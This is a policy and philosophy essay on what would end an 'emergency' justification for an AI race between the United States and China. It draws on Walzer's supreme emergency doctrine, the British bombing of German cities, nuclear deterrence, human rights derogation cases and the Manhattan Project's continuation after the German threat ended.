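# When would an AI race emergency end? Termination conditions for emergency justifications

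## What is an emergency justification for an AI race?

An emergency justification is an argument that a grave and urgent threat permits measures that would otherwise be wrong or unlawful. Governments have made such arguments about wars, epidemics and financial crises. In the past few years, some officials, company heads and writers have begun to make them about artificial intelligence. They argue that the United States and China are racing to build extremely powerful AI, that the loser may end up at the winner's mercy, and that their country must therefore forgo the regulation, testing and restraint it would demand of other dangerous technologies.

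Anyone who argues this way also needs to explain when the emergency would end. If a threat makes a measure permissible, the permission should last as long as the threat does, and someone has to be able to tell when the threat is over. A termination condition is the event or test that, once met, ends the emergency and the permissions based on it. A flood ends when the water goes down, but the termination condition for an AI race is hard to state, even for someone who grants that the emergency is real.

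### What the race is for

In everyday use, an "AI race" is any competition to build better AI. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), defines racing more narrowly, as making decisions about frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) with the main aim of speeding up to reach AGI before anyone else. This definition depends on motive, so a company that rushes out a model because customers will pay for it is not racing in this sense, however fast it moves. A racing government's priorities are to avoid anything that might slow its own developers and to try to slow its rival's.

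Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable people. Definitions vary, which matters if AGI is supposed to be a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set the standard at the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require only most cognitive tasks. Perrigo (2025), in Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, describes a system that can do almost any task better, cheaper and faster than a person. A system could meet one definition years before it met another, and a few researchers already maintain that AGI has arrived.

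Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. In September 2026, President Trump put the term to broader use when he ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Once officials use the word for AI in general, it cannot also mark the point at which somebody has won the race.

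On this view, AGI is worth racing for because it would give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, had complete world domination in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea of an AI race depends on this notion, because a race needs a clearly defined goal state. They point out that there is no GDP race, for example. A decisive strategic advantage could serve as the goal, and they do not see what else could. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026), the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition has no finish line and that countries just keep accumulating dangerous military capabilities.

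### Three senses of "emergency"

People who call the AI race an emergency may be making any of three claims.

The weakest kind is rhetorical. The speaker means that the matter is urgent and deserves money, attention and speed, but not that any rule should give way. One example is *Trump sees the China threat* (Babin, 2026), an article by a congressman. Its headline describes America as doing "whatever it takes" to win, but the summary beneath it favors "smart policy, not government control". Rhetoric of this sort needs no termination condition because it grants no permission that anyone would later have to withdraw.

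A moral claim of emergency is much stronger. The speaker holds that a normally binding limit does not apply now, because respecting it would lead to disaster. The best-known version is the political theorist Michael Walzer's "supreme emergency", a threat so imminent and terrible that it may override even the ban on attacking civilians. For AI, the limit might be the rule against gambling with other people's lives. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. In ordinary times hardly anyone would claim a right to impose that risk on the whole world. Since only the threat makes imposing it permissible, the permission ends when the threat does, whether or not anybody announces it.

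"Emergency" also has a legal sense. An official declares an emergency under a statute and gains powers the official otherwise lacks, as Trump did when he declared an energy emergency in January 2025. A legal emergency has a text and a date, and it ends when someone revokes it or lets it expire, which may be before or after the danger passes.

Listeners can easily mistake one sense for another. A senator may agree that AI is urgent and later find that colleagues think she agreed that safety testing is a luxury. It therefore helps to ask which sense an official is using.

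### What American officials have said

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins by stating that the United States is in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its introduction compares the contest to the space race and calls victory "imperative". The measures that follow are mostly ordinary government actions, such as a request for information about regulations that hinder AI, reviews of past enforcement decisions, and funding choices "consistent with applicable law". The table of contents also lists investment in AI interpretability and control, which are fields of safety research. The emergency is therefore rhetorical, but it matters because the race is the main reason the plan gives for removing rules.

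The plan also contains two incompatible pictures of how the contest ends. One is the space race, which is over and which the United States won by landing people on the Moon. The other is in the epigraph, where Trump calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain" a dominance that is "unquestioned and unchallenged", and maintaining dominance is a task with no end point.

Trump made a similar argument in September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". On this account, being ahead is a reason to keep racing, so a lead, or at least one of the present size,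 does not end the emergency.

Politicians in both parties use such language. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under Chinese control, and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer's warning that a country that falls behind on AI "will fall behind everywhere". When the Action Plan came out, The Hill reported that outside observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the race or the importance of winning it.

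Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, has gone furthest. In the AI strategy issued on January 9, he told his commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to act as its designers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, but Arbel and Tokson read him as using it in that sense and so telling the armed forces to tolerate some risk that their AI will not do what people want.

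Hegseth's instruction to approach risk tradeoffs and other subjective questions "as if we were at war" moves his position from ordinary cost-benefit reasoning toward a moral claim of emergency. Every department trades speed against safety somewhere, but ordinary tradeoffs can be revised case by case. Hegseth settled the balance in advance for a whole class of decisions by appealing to a war that the country was not fighting with its AI rival.

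Hegseth did not claim emergency powers in the legal sense. The strategy creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that may waive only "non-statutory requirements", which leaves every act of Congress in force. In a speech the same month, he promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*), but the same restriction applied, so the department still has only its peacetime legal powers.

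That combination makes it hard to tell when the emergency would be over. Wars end, and someone can revoke the document that declares a legal emergency, but Hegseth expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future". The measurements he ordered include how quickly the department deploys new systems and how widely its staff use them. A good score on either would show that the Pentagon was moving fast, but not whether it still needed to.

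### Four assumptions and how each could fail

Official statements seldom spell out the reasoning behind the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it to argue against it, and find that it typically rests on four assumptions about national self-interest. A moral case would also have to assume that victory for one side would be much better for the world, so whatever undermines the self-interested case will usually undermine the moral one too. If the argument needs all four assumptions, it no longer holds once any one of them fails.

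The first assumption is that AGI, or something comparably powerful, is technically feasible soon. If it turned out to be many decades off, most people would see little reason to suspend normal caution now. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the estimated chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 was 50%, and Rendall and colleagues report that estimated timelines have since shortened quickly. The assumption also expires once AGI exists, because the need to build it first can no longer justify exceptional measures, although there may be a further race to something stronger.

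The second assumption is that whoever controls AGI while competitors lack it gains a decisive strategic advantage. The argument is that automated labor would speed up economic and technological progress, which would then lead to military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would be enough. If AI advances through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so a lead of a few months might decide very little. If they are right, the stakes are much lower, because a country that loses the race could still catch up. Competition in AI would still matter, as it does in other industries, but it would be hard to call it an emergency.

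The third assumption is that a country's security and prosperity depend on who gets the advantage. The usual fear is that an authoritarian state would use it to entrench totalitarian rule across the world. This assumption would weaken if the rival's government changed, or if the rival could bind itself not to use AGI for domination. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might help states make binding commitments. They also point out that an American monopoly might empower dictators at home, so an American win might not remove the danger.

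The fourth assumption is that some other actor is racing, or is likely to. This is where the evidence conflicts most directly with the official language. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged that no AGI race was under way. They noted that governments were putting relatively little money into frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers released many leading models for anyone to download. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They caution that they are judging by what China says and does in public. A well-hidden program would look much the same. The assumption also covers rivals who are merely likely to race later, and evidence about present conduct cannot rule that out.

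Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two countries. In their first version, which represents the view of those who favor racing, each country gets 3 units of value if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs, which they ask readers to trust more than the exact figures. Even against a rival that is certain to hold back, racing brings 4 instead of 3. The extra unit comes from dominating the rival. It might tempt a self-interested government, but it cannot support an emergency justification, because the threat was supposed to come from the rival.

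The two philosophers then revise the payoffs. They cut the value of a mutual race to 1 because of catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone to 3 because domination may not follow. If the rival races with probability p, the expected gain from racing rather than holding back is 1 + p on the original figures and p on the revised ones. The revised case for racing therefore depends entirely on the fourth assumption, and the expected gain shrinks to zero as p does.

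The value of p depends partly on a country's own actions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country which races makes its opponent more likely to race, by convincing it that it has no alternative. Arbel and Tokson expect the same spiral, in which each round of investment is taken as new evidence that the competition is real. A government could therefore prolong the emergency by taking the measures that the emergency was meant to excuse.

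### Candidate endings

An AI race emergency might end in three obvious ways. A country might reach AGI first. It might neutralize its rival, meaning end the rival's ability or will to compete, by force, sabotage, denial of inputs or verified agreement. Or it might gain a secure lead, a margin over rivals large and lasting enough for a stated purpose.

Each is something a country would have to bring about. The four assumptions suggest that the justification could also lapse because someone discovers that a premise was false, for example that AGI confers no decisive advantage or that the rival was never racing. No event would mark such an ending, so a government would notice it only by looking. The White House has recommended that intelligence agencies collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, which would provide some of the necessary evidence, but the recommendation doesn't specify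 what finding would mean the race was over.

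## When does a moral claim of emergency run out?

A government can tell that an emergency is over only if it knows what made it an emergency. For moral claims, a good place to start is "supreme emergency", the exception that Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) makes to the ban on attacking civilians. The phrase comes from Winston Churchill, who applied it to Britain's situation in 1939, which Walzer thinks was too early.

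### Walzer's conditions

For Walzer, the danger in a supreme emergency is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". He requires both because people at war tend to treat imminence alone as enough. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that no ban on bombing would hold, since a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer replies that an army's back is to the wall whenever it is about to lose, and that losing can mean anything from a small border change to the murder of millions. Only the worst of these could excuse an attack on innocent people. His standard is Nazism, whose final victory would have been "immeasurably awful". With some hesitation, he adds that a threat to enslave or exterminate a single nation would count too.

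Walzer also holds that even a near and terrible danger does not permit attacks on the innocent "so long as other means of fighting and winning are available".

If the permission depends on all of this, it can lapse in any of three ways. The danger may shrink, it may stay just as terrible but stop being imminent, or someone may find another way to meet it. None of these requires victory, so on Walzer's account an AI race emergency could easily end before anyone had reached AGI first, neutralized a rival or gained a secure lead.

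A moral emergency can also begin later than people claim. In April 1940, Britain mined the coastal waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's supply of iron ore. Churchill had pressed for this for months on grounds of emergency, but Walzer calls it expediency. The Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and Britain was hoping for a quick victory rather than staving off defeat. Disaster did come within weeks, but Churchill had not foreseen it. Walzer concludes that even a country fighting the Nazis may not reduce the risks of the fight at the expense of innocent people. By that reasoning, a country that leads in AI but worries about losing its lead looks more like Britain in March 1940 than Britain that autumn.

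A defender of racing can fairly reply that if a rival's advantage would be decisive and irreversible, the last minute may be too late to act. But this is a reason for acting early only if the advantage would be decisive, which is one of the assumptions in dispute.

### The bombing of German cities

Walzer's main example is Britain's bombing of Germany. In June 1940 official instructions still forbade indiscriminate bombing. That November, after a German raid on Coventry, the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command received orders to aim at the center of a city. By early 1942 the aiming points were built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories, and Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell thought bombing could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943. The campaign killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000.

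Walzer is prepared to defend Britain's early bombing of German cities. France had fallen, Hitler's armies were winning everywhere, and Bomber Command was the only offensive weapon Britain had. Its planes could fly effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that about two-thirds of them attacked their target, with only a third of those dropping their bombs within five miles of it. In practice Britain had to bomb cities or give up on strategic bombing. Walzer describes the decision as a wager of a "determinate crime" against an immeasurable evil. He thinks leaders may make the wager only if they have studied the case as closely as they can and looked for alternatives, and that the killing remains a crime even when they have to order it.

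He dates this emergency from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, and says that it "passed long before the British bombing reached its crescendo". His main evidence comes from Churchill, who recalled in July 1942 that when Britain was fighting alone, it had said it would win by shattering Germany with bombing. Since then, Churchill said, the losses the Russians had inflicted on the German army and the arrival of American manpower and munitions had "rendered other possibilities open".

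The Nazi regime was at least as murderous in 1942 as it had been in 1940, but a German victory was no longer so close, and Britain had other ways to prevent one. So the permission ran out while the enemy was still undefeated and unreformed, with almost three years of war to come. If Walzer is right about this, it isn't enough to point out that the rival still exists and is still hostile to show that an AI race emergency continues.

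Churchill immediately added that it would still be a mistake to abandon the original idea, because ruthless bombing on a growing scale would cripple Germany's war effort and make life intolerable for most Germans. The raids continued, but the argument for them changed. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, and others now said that destroying cities would end the war sooner and save more lives than it took.

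Walzer regards this as a different argument, because Britain's survival was at stake in 1940 and the later question was how soon it would win and with what losses. He denies that anyone may override the rights of civilians when the only thing at stake is "the speed or the scope of victory". A reader who puts more weight on consequences may disagree, since a shorter war could save lives. (That assumes the bombing shortened the war, and Walzer reports that many experts think a greater effort against targets such as oil refineries would have ended it sooner.) But even that reader should accept that the original justification had expired and that Churchill owed the Germans being bombed a new one.

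Walzer suspects that Britain used Bomber Command partly because it was there, and he finds that Harris's memoirs sometimes read like a bureaucrat defending his office. Navigation improved quickly, so the same aircraft could increasingly hit military targets, and before the invasion of France in June 1944 such targets sometimes had top priority. The attacks on cities continued anyway. Churchill had second thoughts only after the destruction of Dresden in 1945, when he wrote that it was time to review the bombing of cities for the sake of terror, "though under other pretexts". He had observed nearly three years earlier that other possibilities were open.

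Anyone trying to tell whether an AI race emergency has ended could look for the same change in justification. Suppose a government first asks for exceptional latitude because its people might otherwise end up under foreign domination, and some years later asks for the same latitude because a bigger lead would be good for exports. The government may still have a case, but that case no longer rests on the threat of foreign domination.

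Walzer argues that the American defense of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima stretched the emergency argument in another way. In 1940 the British could argue that if they didn't bomb cities, the Nazis would win and do something unspeakable. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War in 1945, argued that the atomic bomb averted a much larger slaughter. But Walzer points out that the United States was itself threatening most of that slaughter, through more firebombing and an invasion, because it insisted on unconditional surrender when it could have tried asking for less. The same objection applies to any danger that racing itself creates, since slowing down is one of the "other means" of averting it.

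### Did Britain have a choice?

Walzer's case depends on the claim that there was no alternative to bombing cities in 1940. Bellamy disputes this in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, arguing that senior airmen had wanted to bomb population centers for more than twenty years. In 1918 Frederick Sykes, the chief of the air staff, wrote that raids on crowded industrial areas would go far to destroy workers' morale. Hugh Trenchard, who ran the air force after the war, explained that the army's policy was to defeat the enemy's army and that his was to defeat the enemy's nation.

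Other officers had different ideas. In lectures to the Army Staff College between 1931 and 1934, John Slessor argued that aircraft could best help in a European land war by attacking supply lines, communications and headquarters, and by supporting troops directly. American airmen attacked supply lines to great effect just before D-Day. Bellamy contends that if Slessor had been the dominant figure instead of Trenchard, the government would have had many more options in late 1940.

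If those options existed, Walzer's own condition was not met and the permission never began. Walzer partly concedes this: he calls his picture of the lone decision-maker a "fantasy", though a morally important one, and says that nobody had a right to Churchill's confidence that only bombers could win the war. But the alternatives may have been missing in 1940 because the air force had failed to develop them over the previous two decades. In that case the emergency was real, but the people who pleaded necessity had helped to create it.

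Something similar could easily happen with AI. A government that makes no effort to work out how to verify an agreement with its rival will have no agreement it can verify when it needs one. It can then truthfully say that no other means will do. So to judge a claim of emergency, one has to ask both whether an alternative is available today and whether anyone tried to make one available.

Bellamy adds that bombing cities didn't work, since German production was more than three times as high in July 1944 as in February 1942. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of that period falls after the point at which Walzer thinks the bombing lost its justification, and the figures don't show how much Germany would have produced without the raids. Bellamy's stronger argument is that Britain survived in 1940 and 1941 because the German air force failed to win control of the skies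 over Britain. This argument concerns the years before that point, and it suggests that Britain's survival depended on defensive means.

British leaders also may not have thought they were acting under a supreme emergency exemption at all. Churchill used the phrase before Walzer thinks any such emergency existed. Throughout the war, even after attacking cities had become policy, ministers told the public that the devastation was a by-product of attacks on industry, rather than defending it as a terrible necessity. They did so mainly because they believed that neither the British nor the American public would support a campaign against civilians. The British public seems to have believed them. Walzer cites surveys showing that as late as 1944 the overwhelming majority of Britons thought the raids were directed solely at military targets.

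A government cannot openly end an emergency exemption that it never openly claimed. A minister could hardly announce that the emergency was over and that the air force would stop aiming at civilians, when the official position was that it had never aimed at them.

### Keeping the exception small

Bellamy's deeper worry is that allowing any exception makes civilians' rights conditional on what other people do. Serb leaders in the 1990s, for example, could have claimed a supreme emergency in Bosnia and Kosovo, because from their own perspective they had reason to expect massacre and expulsion if they lost. Bellamy does not find this argument plausible, but he objects that Walzer's doctrine allows someone to make it.

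Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends the doctrine as "tightly cabined". It covers only nations fighting a just war, and only attacks necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. Lund and Bellamy could both be right. The exception is narrow as Walzer states it, but the people who apply it will be frightened and will be judging their own case.

Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, suggests a reading of Walzer that eases the problem. On this reading, Walzer is thinking aloud about what happens when the stakes rise so high that the circumstances that make ordinary restraints workable break down, rather than proposing to amend the laws of war. If so, nobody acquires a special power that someone must later take away. The restraints bind again once those circumstances return, and a leader who still ignores them is breaking the rules.

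Bellamy's view also requires an end point, even though he absolutely bans targeting civilians. He thinks that in a supreme emergency, but not in an ordinary war, leaders may put their own soldiers' safety ahead of enemy civilians' lives. For example, pilots may fly higher to avoid anti-aircraft fire, even though more bombs will then go astray, as long as they are aiming at military targets.

### Nuclear deterrence as a permanent emergency

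The emergency Walzer identifies in the Second World War lasted about two years. His next chapter describes one that began in 1945 and had already lasted more than thirty years when he wrote that "Supreme emergency has become a permanent condition."

Walzer is talking about nuclear deterrence. Each side in the Cold War tried to prevent a nuclear attack by threatening to destroy the other's cities in return. He thinks it is wrong to threaten mass murder even if the threat works and nobody dies, because a country that makes the threat has committed itself to carrying it out. Yet a country that gave up the threat would be at the mercy of any rival that kept its bombs. Mutual disarmament would be better, but it requires the two sides to work closely together, whereas either can choose deterrence alone. He concludes that deterrence is a bad way of coping with the danger and that there may be no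 other practical one.

Walzer's argument for deterrence is much closer to the case for an AI race than his argument for the bombing is. His defense of the bombing depended on the special evil of Nazism. He says the defense of deterrence requires no particular view of the Soviet regime, only the principle that advances in technology should not put a nation at the mercy of a great power willing to use threats. People who fear a rival with a decisive strategic advantage in AI have much the same fear.

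But they cannot borrow the whole argument. Walzer thinks people put up with deterrence because it has been bloodless. It makes hostages of whole populations, but the hostages lead normal lives and mostly don't notice. If it required governments to lock up millions of people, or to kill some from time to time to show they were serious, nobody would accept it for long. Deterrence does carry a risk of accidental war. But if racing to AGI brings a risk of at least 10% of losing control of the technology, as some of those worried about the race fear, a country imposes that risk through its own work, and would do so even if its rival did nothing.

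Walzer qualifies the word "permanent" at the end of the chapter, where he says that deterrence may fall under the standard of necessity "for the moment", and that "supreme emergency is never a stable position". He holds that what is necessary changes with history, and that people who live by an immoral threat have an obligation to seize opportunities of escape, "even to take risks for the sake of such opportunities". He seems to mean that a permanent emergency is one with no end in sight, and he thinks that those who rely on it have to keep looking for the end. Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* observes that Walzer was writing when the standoff between the superpowers seemed destined to last indefinitely.

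The Catholic bishops of the United States took a similar position in the 1980s. Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, recalls that they gave deterrence a "strictly conditional acceptance" as a "transitional strategy" on the way to disarmament. Sagan thinks part of that condition no longer holds, because technology now offers other means of deterrence. During the Cold War, a Polaris missile fired from an American submarine carried a very large warhead and would have missed its target by more than a mile half the time. The United States now has far more accurate bombs that can be set to a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's power, and conventional weapons can destroy many targets that once seemed to require nuclear ones. He therefore thinks nuclear states should stop threatening cities and instead threaten a rival's armed forces and leaders, with conventional weapons wherever those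 are sufficient.

If Sagan is right, the permission to threaten cities has lapsed because another means appeared, even though the danger of nuclear war remains. Walzer rejected an earlier proposal along these lines by the theologian Paul Ramsey, who suggested aiming only at military targets and relying on the enormous number of civilians who would die anyway to deter the enemy. Walzer objected that a strategist who depends on those deaths can't call them collateral. Sagan agrees, and avoids the objection by arguing that dictators care about their armies, their grip on power and their own lives. He admits that leaders threatened this way could fear a surprise attack and be tempted to strike first, but he prefers that risk to the present one.

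Nye is less hopeful in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, writing that one can condemn mutual assured destruction as a policy "without being able to escape it ...". A government can change its war plans, but as long as both sides have large arsenals, each faces the chance that the other will use its weapons.

In *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, Bass examines six arguments that might justify a state's acquiring nuclear weapons, including supreme emergency, and finds most of them badly flawed. He says the same of the arguments for many established nuclear powers keeping their arsenals. He proposes instead a stringent standard based on the usual principles about when and how states may fight, which would in effect apply to nuclear weapons however extreme the danger.

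### Must a legal emergency be temporary?

Human rights lawyers have given different answers to a version of this question, which arises because treaties let states suspend (or "derogate from") some rights during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation.

The United Nations Human Rights Committee oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) requires that measures derogating from the Covenant be "of an exceptional and temporary nature" and that a state's predominant objective be a return to normality. A state must limit the duration of its measures to what the situation strictly requires, and it must notify other states immediately when it ends them.

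In *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights declined to adopt the rule that an emergency must be temporary. After the September 11 attacks, Britain derogated from the right to liberty to detain foreign terrorism suspects it could not deport. Eleven of them argued that there was no public emergency because the supposed emergency was neither imminent nor temporary. The judges noted the Human Rights Committee's position but replied that their own case law had "never, to date, explicitly incorporated the requirement that the emergency be temporary". They pointed to Northern Ireland, where they had accepted that an emergency lasted many years. They added that the length of an emergency might bear on whether the response was proportionate.

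The Court was also generous about imminence. Al-Qaeda had not yet attacked inside Britain when the government derogated, but in the Court's view officials could reasonably fear an attack "without warning at any time", and a state need not wait for disaster to strike. That is sensible, but it means that a danger that might arrive on any day for years is imminent throughout those years. A government that feared a rival's sudden breakthrough in AI could likewise claim every day that the danger was imminent. The Siracusa Principles, which 31 international lawyers drew up in 1984, are stricter and do not allow a state to impose a measure "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger".

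Britain still lost the case. The Court agreed that there was an emergency but found that Britain had violated the rights of nine of the eleven men. The threat came from British citizens as well as foreigners, but the law allowed the government to detain only foreigners. So even a real and continuing emergency was not enough to justify this particular measure.

The two bodies disagree less than they first seem to, because the Committee was describing measures and the Court was mainly talking about the emergency itself. A danger may go on for decades even if every exceptional response to it should be temporary. Some disagreement remains, because the Court also refused to find Britain's measures invalid for not being temporary, partly on the ground that Parliament reviewed them every year. It evidently thought that a power someone has to keep defending is different from one that just continues.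 Whether such reviews actually end these powers depends on who carries them out.

### Can a danger be both lasting and extreme?

If people who call the AI race an emergency can say what would end it, others can check whether that has happened. If they can't, the race looks like the normal state of the world, and policies for it need ordinary justification. People who propose them have to weigh the drawbacks, consider alternatives and answer those who will bear the risks. When Hegseth invoked wartime standards for a race with no end in sight, he was in effect asking to skip that process indefinitely.

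The best reply is that a danger can be both lasting and extreme. Nuclear war would have been as terrible in 1985 as in 1955. Someone with a chronic illness that might kill them at any moment would not be comforted to hear that this was now normal. If, for thirty years, a rival had the ability to use AI to subjugate everyone else, it would be strange to say that the danger had stopped mattering in year five because people had gotten used to it.

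I think that this reply succeeds against the crude version of the dilemma, on which a long emergency is a contradiction in terms.

But it protects less than it seems to. An emergency justification combines two claims: that the stakes are enormous, and that the usual ways of making and limiting decisions are inadequate. The stakes may stay enormous forever, but the usual ways fail mostly because a government has no time to debate, consult the people it is putting at risk, or build better ones. A government that has faced a danger for ten years has had time to do those things.

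The Netherlands is an example of a country in lasting and extreme danger. Much of it lies below sea level, so it will never be entirely safe from flooding. The Dutch manage this risk through dikes, taxes, legal safety standards and elected water boards, and save emergency measures for when a dike is about to give way. The permanent danger justifies great expense and some restrictions on land use, but the Dutch decide on these through ordinary politics.

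Deterrence is a harder case, because nuclear states have had decades to replace it and have not done so. The replacement that would work best requires their enemies' cooperation. An AI race might be similar. A government could search for an alternative in good faith, fail because its rival refused to cooperate, and still face the same danger with the same poor options. It would then be unfair to say that the government could no longer claim an emergency.

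Even so, such a government would owe others some evidence that it is looking for a way out. Walzer's obligation to seize opportunities of escape lets outsiders check what the government has offered its rival and what risks it has taken to get an agreement, even when nobody can name an end date. The government would therefore need to keep a record of its attempts to end the emergency.

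## Did the atomic bomb project stop when its first reason ended?

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, continued after its first reason ended. It began out of fear that Nazi Germany would build a bomb. Germany limited itself to small-scale research in 1942 and surrendered in May 1945, but the Americans still tested a bomb that July and dropped two on Japan in August. Britain also kept bombing German cities after its first argument for doing so had expired, but Germany was still fighting at the time.

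### The fear of a German bomb

On August 2, 1939, the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt urging him to start an atomic project. According to *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg’s last reactor experiment*, Germany's project had begun in April, and until 1942 Americans mostly thought they were catching up. In *FDR and the bomb*, Wellerstein (2016) cites an intermediary's report that Roosevelt agreed the goal was "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up".

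The natural termination condition for that goal is that the Nazis cannot build a bomb. But a second goal soon joined it. Makhijani (1995), in *"Always" the target*, quotes a March 1942 memo in which Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, told the president that atomic bombs might determine the outcome of the war and that it would be very serious if the enemy got them first. Roosevelt approved full-scale production that June. The report he approved described the necessary factories in detail, but Wellerstein finds nothing in it about whether the bomb was meant as a deterrent or a weapon to use.

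General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the project that September, later insisted that the second goal had been the main one. He wrote in his memoir, in a passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria, that the decision to make an all-out effort was based on using the bomb to end the war. Groves had a motive to say this after Hiroshima, but Bush's memo partly supports him.

### When did the Allies know?

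The Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research but never turned it into an industrial program. The Velvet Rocket's *The Nazi Nuclear Program* (2009) attributes this to the priorities of Germany's leaders, who spent heavily on rockets and jet planes and "did not really try" to build an atomic bomb.

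It is harder to say when the Allies found out. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) gives the earliest date, the summer of 1942, when a Norwegian source told the British that Germany was sending its heavy water, a material for reactor research, to a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig, not to a single large site. This suggested that the work was still experimental, but it did not rule out something bigger elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994) is more cautious, saying that the British were convinced by the summer of 1943 and the Americans by the summer of 1944. When Michael Perrin, who advised British intelligence on nuclear matters, told Groves the British view in 1943, Groves answered that Perrin might be right, "but I don't believe you".

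Groves had some excuse. In June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt that nobody really knew how the Germans were doing. In August the committee overseeing the project warned that if the war dragged on, Germany might get a bomb first and the United States might have to endure the first attacks.

The best evidence came from Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe. By November 1944 its head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Preston (2017) maintains, however, that the Allies learned there was no threat only shortly before Germany surrendered. The disagreement is largely about how much certainty counts as knowing. Groves wanted a great deal of certainty, and held that "unless and until we had positive knowledge to the contrary", he had to assume that Germany's best scientists were working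 on a bomb with their government's full support.

The project began on a suspicion and continued despite strong evidence against it. This was reasonable while Hitler was still fighting, because underestimating him could have been catastrophic. That justification ended when Germany surrendered on May 8, 1945, but Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, finds that the surrender had little effect on the plans for using the bomb.

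### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using one. He arrived at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, in January 1944. He described what followed in a 1985 essay, excerpted in *Rotblat Account* on the website of the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

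That March, Groves came to dinner at the house where Rotblat was staying with James Chadwick, the head of the British team. According to Rotblat, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked because the Soviet Union was an ally and thousands of its people were dying every day fighting the Germans.

The exact wording of Groves's remark matters, but it is uncertain. Rotblat vouched only for its meaning. In his 1989 retelling, in the museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, he said Groves had called subduing Russia one purpose of the project, which is a less startling claim. In *Groves interview Fred Freed* (1963), Groves said that almost from the start he had wanted to keep the project's secrets from Russia, which he saw as a future enemy. That makes the remark plausible, though wanting to keep a secret from a country is different from building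 a weapon to subdue it.

Rotblat's other reason for leaving was that Germany no longer seemed to be in the race. He reasoned that if the bomb was taking the Americans so long, the Germans could hardly build one first. In 1989 he recalled that Chadwick had brought him intelligence in October 1944 that Germany was not working on a bomb. His interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, questioned the date because it came before the Alsos findings, but Rotblat was sure of it. The date fits the view that American officials had reached their conclusion about Germany that summer.

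When Rotblat asked to leave, the security officers produced a thick file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that much of it was made up. They let him go but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so he and Chadwick agreed to say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

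*The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) still gives the usual account, that Rotblat left Los Alamos on moral grounds. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that papers in his archive are inconsistent with some of what he said about his time there. His memories of private conversations therefore call for some caution, but the evidence that the project continued after its first purpose ended does not depend on them.

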